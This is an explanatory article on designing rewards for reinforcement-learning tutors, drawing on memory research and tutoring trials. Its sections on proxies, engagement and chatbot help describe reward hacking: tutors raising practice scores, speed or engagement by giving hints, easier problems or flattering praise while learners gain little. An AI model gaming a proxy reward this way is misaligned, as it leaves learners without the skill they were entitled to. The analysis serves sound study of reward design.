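# Reward design for reinforcement-learning tutors that aim at long-term skill

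## What a reinforcement-learning tutor is, and why practice scores are not learning

A reinforcement-learning tutor is a computer program that teaches a person by making a series of decisions, such as which problem to set, when to give a hint, what to reply, or how firmly to steady a trainee's hand on a joystick. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a number called the reward. The designer doesn't have to specify how to teach, but does have to define what counts as success, and training will push the program towards that definition even if it doesn't match what the designer intended.

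A tutor's success should be judged by long-term skill, which is what the learner can do without any help some weeks after the lesson (retention) and on tasks the lesson never covered (transfer). Long-term skill can't be measured during the lesson, so designers have to reward something they can measure instead. Psychologists knew long before anyone trained a tutor that the most obvious candidate, the learner's current performance, is a poor guide to long-term skill.

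### A lesson as a decision process

A ten-year-old is learning to add fractions. The screen shows 1/3 + 1/4, and the child adds the tops and the bottoms and types 2/7. The tutor can set a new problem, give a hint (look for a number that both 3 and 4 divide into), or show the full solution. It gives the hint. The child types 7/12, which is right, and the tutor must choose again. It can make thirty such choices in the lesson.

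Mathematicians call this kind of situation a Markov decision process. Its *state*, s, is everything at present that affects what happens next: the problem on the screen, the hints so far, the time left and, above all, what the child knows. An *action*, a, is one of the tutor's options. The *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, such as the chance that a hint turns a child who doesn't understand common denominators into one who does. The *reward* R(s, a) is the number the tutor receives for taking action a in state s. A *policy* is the tutor's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of choices, here thirty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

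One more quantity, the *discount factor* γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1)

where r₀ is the reward for the first choice, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor can look like a technicality. For teaching it isn't. Suppose a test follows the thirtieth choice. Seen from the start of the lesson, a point on that test is worth about 0.74 of an immediate point if γ is 0.99, and about 0.04 if γ is 0.9. A tutor with the second setting that also earns something for each correct answer along the way will all but ignore the test.

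The tutor cannot directly observe one part of the state, the child's knowledge. It observes only the child's typed answers, and a child who types 7/12 may understand or may have followed the hint mechanically. Teaching is therefore a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds an observation function that gives the probability of each possible observation in each hidden state. The tutor bases its decisions on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and updates that belief after every answer.

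Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how help affects that belief. Suppose a child who understands the material answers correctly 90% of the time, a child who doesn't guesses correctly 20% of the time, and the tutor starts at even odds. One correct answer raises the probability of understanding to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Now suppose the tutor gives a hint that lets 80% of the children who don't understand answer correctly too. A correct answer then raises the probability only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, so the hint improves the score but makes it much weaker evidence of understanding.

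Finding the best policy under this kind of uncertainty is generally computationally intractable, so designers approximate it, often by choosing the action that would be best if it were the tutor's last.

The idea of treating lessons this way is about as old as the mathematics. In 1960 Ronald Howard published a founding text on Markov decision processes and a two-page paper suggesting that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried the idea on real students for a 1962 dissertation, probably the first such test. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik then studied planning with hidden states in general, and wrote in his 1971 dissertation that the teaching problem had prompted the work. At Stanford, the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Patrick Suppes were building mathematical models of learning and deriving teaching policies from them.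 The work nearly stopped in the mid-1970s. It picked up again around 2000 with intelligent tutoring systems, and attracted new researchers in the 2010s, when online courses began to produce large amounts of data and reinforcement learning was combined with deep neural networks.

### Atkinson's four ingredients

*Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972) lists what a designer has to specify before deriving the best way to teach anything: a model of the learning process, the allowed instructional actions, the objective, and a scale that assigns a cost to each action and a payoff to reaching the objective. In reinforcement learning, the learning model supplies the states and the transition function, the allowed actions are the action set, and the objective and scale together make up the reward. The policy is the teaching method derived from them. In the fractions lesson, the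 cost of a full worked solution might be the minute it takes to read, and there might be a payoff for each kind of problem the child can solve at the end.

So half the list concerns the reward, and an example from Atkinson shows how much depends on it. A school must divide a fixed amount of computer time among first-graders learning to read. A fitted curve predicts each child's score at the end of the year from the minutes that child gets. Atkinson held the children, the curve and the total time constant and computed the best allocation under different objectives. Maximising the class average raised the predicted average 15% above what equal shares would give, but it also raised the variance by roughly 15%, because the fast learners pulled away. Minimising the differences between children cut the variance by 12% but lowered the average. Atkinson preferred a compromise, which maximised the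 average on condition that the computer time did not widen the spread of scores. It raised the average by 8% and reduced variability by 6%. No school had tried any of these allocations, so the figures are predictions from a model, but they show that the same theory of learning can lead to quite different teaching depending on the objective.

All of these objectives refer to a reading test at the end of the year. Atkinson wrote that assigning costs and returns is fairly straightforward in the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term", and the paper covers only returns tied to a specific instructional task. It also describes an experiment on German vocabulary, with a test one week after the lesson, in which the successful policy produced an unusually high error rate *during* the lesson. This contradicted a widely accepted principle of the programmed instruction of the day. Atkinson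 considered the result an anomaly that called for new experiments, but research on human memory has since made it look much less anomalous.

### Learning and performance

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews several decades of that research. It defines *learning* as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support retention and transfer, and *performance* as what can be measured during practice or straight after it, which fluctuates. Either can improve without the other.

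Learning can happen without any visible improvement in performance. In a classic 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer errors. Another never found food and kept making many errors. The third group got no food until day 11, and until then it made about as many errors as the unfed rats. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped immediately to about the level of the rats that had always been fed, because it had been learning the maze during the ten days without food.

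Something similar happens when people keep practising after their scores are already perfect. In a 1929 study of word lists, one group stopped as soon as it could recall every word, while another continued for as many trials again. The second group's score could not rise during the extra trials, but the group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later.

The opposite case, in which performance improves but little learning takes place, matters more for tutors. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 study in which people used a joystick to track a moving target. Another person physically guided some of them, while the others practised alone. The guided group did better during training, largely because of the guide, and also on the first tests afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

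*Assessing Our Own Competence* (Robert Bjork, 1999) sets out an explanation that he and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992, in which everything a person has learned has two strengths. *Storage strength* is how deeply it is embedded among other things the person knows. *Retrieval strength* is how easily it comes to mind now, given the available cues and how recently it was used. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. In this theory, storage strength never declines, and people forget because they lose access to what they have learned.

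The theory's most useful claim for tutoring is that the easier something is to retrieve during practice, the less storage strength the practice adds. A child who has just read the hint about common denominators has the method fully in mind, so solving the next problem is easy and adds little. Solving the same problem twenty minutes later, with the method half forgotten, is harder and adds more. Anything that raises performance during practice will therefore tend to slow lasting learning.

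Bjork says that the theory is not a process model. It describes the direction of effects but not their size, so a designer can't use it to compute a child's storage strength. But it does identify the designer's difficulty, which is that the answers a tutor records reflect retrieval strength, while the skill the designer wants depends on storage strength.

### Two experiments

Both of the experiments below compare ways of practising, and in both the way that looked worse at first did better later.

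Simon and Bjork (2001), in *Metacognition in Motor Learning*, taught 48 students three patterns of five keystrokes on a computer's number pad. Each pattern had its own target duration (900, 1,200 or 1,500 milliseconds), which the students tried to match, with feedback after every attempt. Everyone completed 30 correct sequences of each pattern. Half the students practised in blocks, finishing one pattern before starting the next. The other half practised the patterns mixed together in an unpredictable order. The next day they all performed the patterns again, with the keys shown on the screen but no reminder of the target times and no feedback on timing.

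During practice, the blocked group missed the target time by 5.68% on average and the mixed group by 8.85%. A day later, the blocked group's error had more than tripled to 19.68%, while the mixed group's had risen only to 10.80%. The mixed group also recalled 83.3% of the target times and the blocked group 43.1%, so some of the gap may come from forgetting the times rather than losing the ability to hit them, though either one makes a person worse at performing the skill.

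The design goes back to a 1979 experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan, in which people learned to knock over small wooden barriers in set orders. There too, the blocked group was faster during training, but the mixed group did better on tests ten minutes and ten days later. The mixed group also did better on a new pattern, so the advantage applied to transfer as well as retention.

The result is just as clear with verbal material. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they remembered of the other, without feedback. Five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tried to recall. After two days the order had reversed, with 54% for the reread passage and 68% for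 the other. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%.

In a second experiment, 180 students each had four periods with a single passage, and the split between reading and recall varied between students. At the end they rated, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

| Four practice periods | Times read | Expected memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
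|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who read the passage fourteen times were the most confident and, a week later, remembered the least. (The difference between one recall period and three, 56% against 61%, was too small to be statistically reliable. The gap between either of them and pure rereading was not.)

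Students took the five-minute test in these experiments without help, with a blank sheet and no passage, yet it still ranked the methods in the wrong order. A measure of long-term skill therefore needs a delay as well as the removal of help. The closest this field has to a direct measurement is a *delayed test*, an unassisted test given days, weeks or months after teaching. In a review of motor skills, *Learning-performance distinction and memory processes for motor skills* (2012), Kantak and Winstein also concluded that delayed retention or transfer indicates learning better than performance at the end of practice does.

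### Desirable difficulties, and undesirable ones

Robert Bjork calls conditions like mixed practice and self-testing *desirable difficulties*. They make practice harder but the learning more durable. Spacing out sessions and varying the task are also desirable difficulties. In a 1978 study, some children threw beanbags at a target always from three feet, while others threw from two and four feet but never from three. The second group was more accurate when tested at three feet. Giving feedback less often can also help. In a task resembling a tennis backhand, people who got a summary after every 15 attempts did better 48 hours later than people who got feedback after each one, although the constant feedback had helped during training.

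Bjork (2009), in *Structuring the Conditions of Training to Achieve Elite Performance*, warns that many of the difficulties one can create for learners are bad for them both during the lesson and afterwards, so a tutor should not simply make things hard. A difficulty is desirable when dealing with it makes the learner do useful mental work, such as recalling a half-forgotten method or telling apart two kinds of problem. Learners who lack the background or motivation to deal with it do none of that work. A child who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and has never met a common denominator, will gain nothing from a shuffled set of twenty fraction problems with no hints.

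A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that a learner cannot overcome a difficulty, because a failed attempt can help if something useful follows it. Soderstrom and Bjork report experiments in which people had to guess the partner of a word (whale, say, where the answer was mammal) and nearly always guessed wrong. After seeing the right answer, they remembered it better than people who had only read the pair. Whether a difficulty helps depends on the learner, the task and what happens next, and the researchers treat the boundary between helpful and useless difficulties as an open question.

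Practice scores alone therefore cannot show a tutor's designer whether the learner is building lasting skill. A high score may mean that the learner has mastered the material or that the tutor is doing the work. A low score may mean that the practice is building durable skill or that the learner is lost, so rewarding the tutor for the learner's errors would be no improvement.

### Proxies and reward hacking

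A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the real goal, which here is long-term skill. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward in a way that does not serve the goal or harms it. This requires no intent to cheat, because the program simply repeats whatever raised its reward. It will hack the reward whenever it can raise the proxy without improving long-term skill and doing so is easier than improving that skill.

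Human instructors have long been in this position. Bjork points out in the 2009 chapter that people who run training programmes are likely to be judged by how their trainees perform during training. Good measures of later performance on the job are usually lacking, and when they exist, instructors may never receive them in a form that connects a result to the training behind it. Instructors can then drift, in good faith, from methods with lasting benefits to ones that produce quick improvement.

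Learners' own judgments of their progress are also unreliable. In a 1978 study of British postal workers learning to type on a new keyboard, the group with the most concentrated schedule learned least efficiently but was the most satisfied with its training. Students in Simon and Bjork's blocked group also overestimated their learning. Just before the final test, after a day away from the task, they predicted that they would miss the target times by about 8%, but they missed by almost 20%.

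A reinforcement-learning tutor faces the same problem as the instructors, but it searches far more thoroughly for ways to raise the measured score. Long-term skill can't be observed directly, so the designer must reward a visible substitute. Long-term skill also takes time to show, and the substitutes available soonest are the most convenient to train on, but help and recency inflate them. If the fractions tutor earns a point for every correct answer and hints are free, its best policy is likely to be a generous hint before every problem. Nothing in the thirty exchanges would look wrong. A test the following week might reveal that the student had learned little, but it would give a single score for all thirty choices, after a week of school and forgetting, and the tutor would still have to work out which hints had hurt learning.

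## Rewarding scores, speed and engagement during practice

The easiest rewards to compute are those a program can record during the lesson, such as whether an answer is right, how long it took, and whether the learner is still there. None of these is the real goal, so a designer may add a later test to the reward and hope that the combination is balanced. The designer can check this with some arithmetic, which is worth doing before training starts.

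### How much a later test has to count

Take an invented case. A tutor can give a learner massed practice, with all the problems of one kind in a single sitting, or spaced practice, with the same problems spread over several sittings. Massed practice leads to a score of 0.90 during practice and 0.50 on an unassisted test a month later. Spaced practice leads to 0.75 and 0.65. The designer sets the reward to

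R = w × practice score + (1 − w) × later test score

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Massed practice then earns 0.50 + 0.40w and spaced practice earns 0.65 + 0.10w. These are equal when w is 0.5. Above that, a tutor that maximises R will choose massed practice, even though learners remember less from it.

| | Practice | A month later | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
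| Massed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Spaced | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The break-even point is one half only because the gap between the methods is 0.15 on both measures. In the memory experiments described earlier, the gap was larger on the later test. With Roediger and Karpicke's recall figures, the reward would favor rereading over self-testing only if the five-minute test carried more than 70% of the weight and the test a week later carried the rest. With Simon and Bjork's keystroke patterns, it would favor blocked practice only if practice accuracy carried more than about 74% of the weight. So a mixed reward that includes practice scores can work.

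The discount factor shrinks the value of a later test, so the test counts for less in training than the designer's chosen weight suggests. A test 60 steps away keeps 55% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.2% at 0.9. Suppose the tutor earns one point for each correct answer over 60 practice problems, and then M points multiplied by the test score. Compared with spaced practice, massed practice earns an average of 0.15 more points per problem but loses 0.15 × M points on the test. With no discounting, spaced practice earns more in total if M is above 60. At 0.99, M has to be above about 83. At 0.9, it has to be above 5,500, so the tutor would still choose massed practice if the designer made the test worth a thousand correct answers.

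There are good reasons to choose a low discount factor. Predictions about the distant future are noisy, and a tutor that plans on them with little data can overfit to chance patterns. Still, three of the tutors described below used discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

### Time per problem and levels completed

Speed was one of the first practice measures used to train reinforcement-learning tutors. In *ADVISOR*, Beck et al. (2000) added a machine-learning component to AnimalWatch, a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren, and trained it to minimise the time spent on each problem. It achieved that goal in a grade-school trial.

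It is harder to tell what the children gained, because time per problem can fall for different reasons. It falls when a child becomes fluent, which is valuable, but also when the tutor picks easier problems or supplies the step on which the child is stuck. All three earn the same reward, and the tutor can do the last two immediately, while fluency takes weeks to develop.

A larger trial, reported in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014), rewarded a tutor for keeping people playing. It used Refraction, a puzzle game in which players split laser beams into fractions to give each spaceship the right amount of power. More than 500,000 people had played the game, but many online players quit early. The early game teaches seven concepts, each through two to four levels. At six points the tutor chose which concept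 came next, so it left one out. It earned one point for each concept a player completed after the first, and the point for the last concept also required finishing a test level.

Mandel and colleagues didn't reward learning directly because players could leave whenever they liked, which made a test on exit impractical. They argue that players can't learn from a game after they quit, and that finishing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept. They also concede that players can get through most levels by trial and error, which is one reason the first concept earned no reward.

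They trained the tutor on records of 11,300 players who had met the concepts in random order. The program condensed thousands of measurements of each person's play into a few features, which it learned by predicting how soon a player would quit. They planned with a discount factor of 0.5 because this gave better policies with sparse data, although the reward they cared about had no discounting. At the first choice, completing the sixth concept therefore counted about 3% as much as completing the next one.

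The team chose the best candidate tutor using importance sampling, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have done. They then ran it in a live trial with 500 players in each of four groups. It earned 32% more reward than either a random order or the order that the game's designers had worked out by hand, a difference of 0.38 of a concept, or about one extra level per player. The designers' order did no better than the random one.

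The tutor mostly chose between two fixed sequences, depending on how a player had done in the introduction. As far as Mandel and colleagues could tell, players who did well went on to halves, which involve mathematics, and players who did poorly went on to spatial puzzles that involve none.

This could be good teaching, because a struggling player who gets through some laser puzzles may stay for the fractions. Since the tutor could omit only one concept, anyone who stayed to the end would meet most of the mathematics. But the tutor could also be earning reward from players who leave before the harder fractions. It received the same reward for a set of spatial puzzles as for a set on ninths, so without a separate test of fractions, the 32% improvement is consistent with either explanation.

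### A simulated tutor with no forgetting

It is easier to see how a reward shapes teaching in a simulator, where the designer knows everything about the learner. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) simulates a course in which the learner's mastery of each concept is a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the tutor can teach, quiz or review. It loses 1 point per step, gains 1 for a correct quiz answer, loses 0.20 for an incorrect one, and gains 500 when every concept reaches level 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

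With these numbers, a correct quiz answer exactly cancels the penalty for the step, while teaching and reviewing each lose a point. Discounting reduces the bonus to about 36 points when it is 25 steps away and about 10 when it is 37 steps away, which adds a strong incentive to finish quickly on top of the explicit penalty for each step.

Hallmark trained the tutor on 2,000 simulated lessons and repeated the training with ten random seeds. A fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing took 37.33 steps to bring the learner to full mastery. The trained tutor took 25.25 steps when it saw only a summary of the learner's progress, and 26.14 when it saw the learner's level on every concept. Quizzes made up 36.1% of its actions in the summary version and 38.6% in the detailed one, compared with 33.3% in the fixed cycle. Reviews fell to about 30%.

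Hallmark reads this as a tutor favouring whatever the reward reinforces at once, at the expense of balanced teaching. The mechanism is plausible, but the shift is small. In a lesson of 25 steps, a quiz share of 36.1% means about nine quizzes, when equal shares would give a little over eight. Since the lessons also became shorter, the trained tutor gave fewer quizzes in total than the fixed cycle, which gave about twelve. Nor is extra quizzing obviously bad, given the benefits of self-testing. (One oddity in the results is that a tutor choosing at random also took 37.33 steps on average, with no variation at all between seeds. That is a strange thing for a random policy to do, so the size of the saving deserves some caution.)

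The simulator's lack of forgetting matters more than the extra quiz. A concept that reaches level 3 stays there without review or spacing, so the fastest route to mastery is the best one by construction. Changing the reward alone would not fix this, as Hallmark recognises, because a tutor cannot learn to time its reviews if the state doesn't include how long ago the learner last recalled a concept. Hallmark proposes adding that information, letting mastery decay over time, and giving a delayed bonus for mastery that lasts. Until someone makes these changes, the saving of 12 steps applies only to a simulator without forgetting. Nobody has tested the tutor on a person.

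### Engagement

The usual argument for rewarding engagement comes from Mandel and colleagues, who point out that a learner who leaves can't learn. This argument is good but limited. In tutors that teach by conversation, designers can measure much more than whether a learner stays. They can count messages, look for signs of curiosity, or have another program judge the whole exchange.

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, did this with Dutch high-school students on a commercial tutoring platform. The tutor was a large language model. A small trained program, the router, used the subject and topic to choose which of 20 sets of teaching instructions the model would follow. For example, one set had the model teach by asking questions, and another had it ask the student to explain the subject back. After the conversation, a second language model answered 14 yes-or-no questions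 about the transcript. The router's reward was a weighted sum of these answers, passed through a smoothing function.

Education experts rated 138 conversations, and Chang and colleagues found the weights by calculating how strongly each feature correlated with the ratings.

| Feature of the conversation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Learner reflects on or corrects a mistake | 0.436 |
| Learner's answers are mostly correct | 0.387 |
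| Learner answers at least two questions | 0.368 |
| Tutor gives support step by step | 0.341 |
| Learner sends more than three substantive messages | 0.315 |
| Learner shows understanding | 0.150 |
| Learner asks at least two questions on the topic | −0.016 |
| Learner shows curiosity | −0.161 |

Sending a fourth message counts for twice as much as showing understanding, and a student who asks why something is true *lowers* the tutor's reward. These weights may accurately describe the 138 conversations. Perhaps the curious students asked more because they were lost, or wandered off the point. But weights in a reward also determine which behaviour the router is trying to bring about, and a correlation in old transcripts doesn't show what would happen if a tutor tried to increase one feature and reduce another. A tutor can also produce several of the heavily rewarded features by asking easy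 questions, which students will answer often, quickly and correctly.

The discount factor here was 0 because the router made one choice per conversation and each conversation was treated separately. Nothing after the last message could affect the reward, so it was the same whether a student remembered the material a week later or forgot it overnight.

In simulation, the trained router scored 0.694, against 0.640 and 0.647 for two fixed sets of instructions. In March and April 2026, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned real students either to the router or to the platform's standard instructions, and collected 656 conversations from 359 students. Over the whole trial, the router averaged 0.565 and the standard instructions averaged 0.569, so the router did not raise even the score it was training on.

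In simulation, the router had favoured instructions named after the physicist Richard Feynman, which have the student explain the subject to the tutor. With real students it moved towards a "Coach" style, which is warm and supportive and opens every reply with praise or an acknowledgement. Coach conversations scored 0.622 on average and Feynman conversations 0.558, though there were only 45 Coach conversations. Explaining a subject in one's own words is close to self-testing, so the score may have steered the router away from a desirable difficulty. Teenagers typing on a phone after school may also find the Feynman method annoying and get nothing from it. The score can't show whether either explanation is right, because it doesn't measure anything after the conversation ends.

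The platform did have one measure from outside the conversation, whether students went on to formal exercises the same day. They did so after 19.6% of conversations under the standard instructions, 19.1% when the router used its preferred choice, and 28.1% when it picked more randomly in order to explore, but the differences were not statistically significant. Conversations that led to exercises had scored slightly higher than those that didn't (0.599 against 0.560). This is some support for the score, but a keen student will both talk more and practise more whatever the tutor does. Accuracy on the exercises was 76% after a student's higher-scoring conversations and 70% after the lower-scoring ones, but that comparison had only 56 cases, and chance could easily explain the difference.

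Chang and colleagues also found that the router shortened the longer conversations by about three turns, which they count as greater efficiency. Across all conversations, length did not differ reliably. Even in the longer ones, students may have taken fewer turns because they understood sooner or because they gave up sooner. Time per problem was ambiguous in the same way in AnimalWatch, about 25 years earlier.

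### Taking the help away

Several experiments with chatbots give more direct evidence than the trained tutors do of how far practice measures can differ from what people can do alone. These chatbots were not trained to raise practice scores. But the experimenters recorded how people performed with help, which is what a reward for practice scores would use, and then took the help away.

The best-known study is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions that covered roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked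 like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers.

During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without a chatbot, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When students later worked without a chatbot, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had one. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

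A tutor that could choose among these three ways of practising, with the practice grade as its reward, would choose GPT Tutor, which is defensible. If GPT Tutor were unavailable, it would choose GPT Base over the textbook, even though GPT Base leaves students worst off. The size of the practice gain is also misleading, because the 127% improvement did not lead to a comparable gain once students lost access to the chatbot.

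*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter online experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. A randomly chosen group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers.

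With the AI available, people solved more problems and skipped fewer. Once it was gone, both differences reversed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is almost certainly too large. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the unaided group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers among the AI users. To fix this in the second experiment, they screened everyone with a pretest before giving any help. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar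 of worked pretest solutions and removed it when the AI group lost the AI, in case losing help was itself upsetting. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

Skipping is a fairly pure measure of whether people are willing to keep trying, and in the first experiment people skipped less as long as they had the AI. Rewarding a tutor for engagement would therefore have rewarded it for continuing to supply answers.

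People were randomly assigned in these three experiments, so the AI caused the differences described so far. The second experiment also contains a more dramatic comparison that was not randomized. Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are the problem. The groups had similar pretest scores, which helps, but the pretest had only three easy problems and couldn't measure much about who would persist with harder ones. Having an AI and ignoring it is also unlikely to explain the 89%, since the randomly assigned group with no AI solved 77%. The people who didn't use it were probably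 better at fractions or more determined.

Liu and colleagues tested people straight away, so their results don't directly measure retention. The results still deserve to be taken seriously because the easier way of practising was behind within minutes, whereas in the memory experiments it usually fell behind only after a delay. Whether the gap would grow or fade over a week is unknown, and the participants were paid volunteers in a quarter-hour session with no particular reason to learn fractions.

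Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost for using help. In each puzzle, people used five logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then alone again. One group had no help in the middle period. The other two could click a button that revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The analysis covered 124 people.

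People asked for help more often when it was cheap, 6.67 times each against 3.33 when it was expensive. Wu and colleagues measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute. Between the first and last periods, this rose by 1.95 for people with no help, 1.66 for those with expensive help, and 1.32 for those with cheap help. That order is consistent with help displacing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in improvement between cheap help and none, and the difference in requests, are significant only on a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10). All three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly at the end. People took clearly longer per puzzle after cheap help, averaging 112 seconds against 92 after none. The average after expensive help was 87 seconds, so there is no sign that expensive help slowed people down.

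Two further findings depend on how people chose to behave. Those who asked for help at least once ended at 3.42 objects per minute, and those who never asked ended at 3.86. The second group included 33 people who could have had help but didn't want it, so some of this gap may reflect existing differences between the groups. Wu and colleagues also measured solo time, the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, after allowing for their initial ability, while the number of requests made no difference. The interval around the estimate for solo time only just excludes zero, and Wu and colleagues call the result an association. Solo time could serve as a reward because it is available during the lesson and has some connection to later skill, but a tutor could raise it by answering slowly.

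Wu and colleagues' most relevant result for reward design came from using each person's performance in the middle period to predict their performance in the last one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used help, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. Whatever the cause, anyone who judges skill from assisted work will overrate the people who rely on help.

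### Trials in which help worked

Other trials, which are not obviously worse experiments, have found that AI help improves learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group gained 17%, and the group without help gained 1.85%. The group with human-written help gained somewhat less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A randomised trial reported in gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* found that high-school students did better on a final test when their AI tutor personalised their problems. The researchers estimate that the improvement equals six to nine months of schooling.

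*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found that the apparent benefits of AI did not vary significantly with the length of the trial or the type of assessment. If short trials and convenient measures were inflating those benefits, we would expect them to vary with both. The result is only mildly reassuring, because failing to detect a difference between groups of studies is weak evidence that none exists, and grouping studies by type of assessment is not the same as grouping them by whether students could still use the AI during it.

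These results are compatible with the harmful ones if the effect depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. A tutor that personalises the problems can still leave the student to solve them, whereas a sidebar preloaded with the answers lets the student skip that work. Differences between the comparison groups may also explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer, so their unaided group practised with feedback, and an AI that supplied answers added little except a way to avoid practising. A learner who is stuck without feedback has more to gain from a worked solution.

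## Rewarding an estimate of what the learner knows

Because a correct answer may come from a guess or a hint, a designer may prefer to reward an estimate of the knowledge behind it. The estimate comes from a *learner model*, a statistical model that infers hidden knowledge or skill from behaviour. The program updates the estimate after every answer, and the tutor earns reward when the estimate rises. (The behaviour doesn't have to be an answer. A coach for drone pilots, for example, can infer skill from how a person flies.)

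The estimate is available immediately, unlike the result of a test next month, and a good model of the learner can account for guessing and even forgetting. But any mistake in the model also makes the reward wrong.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The best-known learner model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers built it for a tutor that taught students to write short programs. It treats each skill separately and assumes that the learner either knows the skill or doesn't. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets out its four parameters and plots its behaviour with these values:

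| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(L₀) | Learner knows the skill at the start | 0.36 |
| P(T) | Learner picks up an unknown skill on any one problem | 0.10 |
| P(G) | Learner guesses correctly without knowing the skill | 0.30 |
| P(S) | Learner slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it | 0.05 |

Suppose that the learner gets the first problem right. Someone who knows the skill does so 95% of the time and someone who doesn't does so 30% of the time, so the probability that this learner knew the skill is

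(0.36 × 0.95) / (0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.30) = 0.342 / 0.534 = 0.64

The learner may also have learned the skill by working on the problem, so the model adds 10% of the remaining 0.36, which brings the estimate to 0.68. Two more correct answers raise the estimate to 0.88 and then 0.96. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.13.

Before the learner answers, the model predicts a 53% chance of a correct answer. Averaged over both outcomes, weighted by their chances, the new estimate is 0.424. This is 0.064 higher than before, which equals the chance that the learner didn't know the skill and learned it on this problem (0.64 × 0.10). So if the parameters are right, the tutor can raise the average estimate only by teaching, because drops after wrong answers offset the gains from lucky correct ones. In that case, rewarding the estimate is much better than rewarding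 correct answers.

### Two rewards on one model

Many tutors keep setting problems on a skill until the estimated probability that the learner knows it passes 95%, then move on. The matching reward is one point the first time each skill's estimate passes 95%. Another reasonable reward is one point for every skill the learner actually knows at the end. The tutor can't observe that number, but it can maximise the expected number, which is the sum of its estimates.

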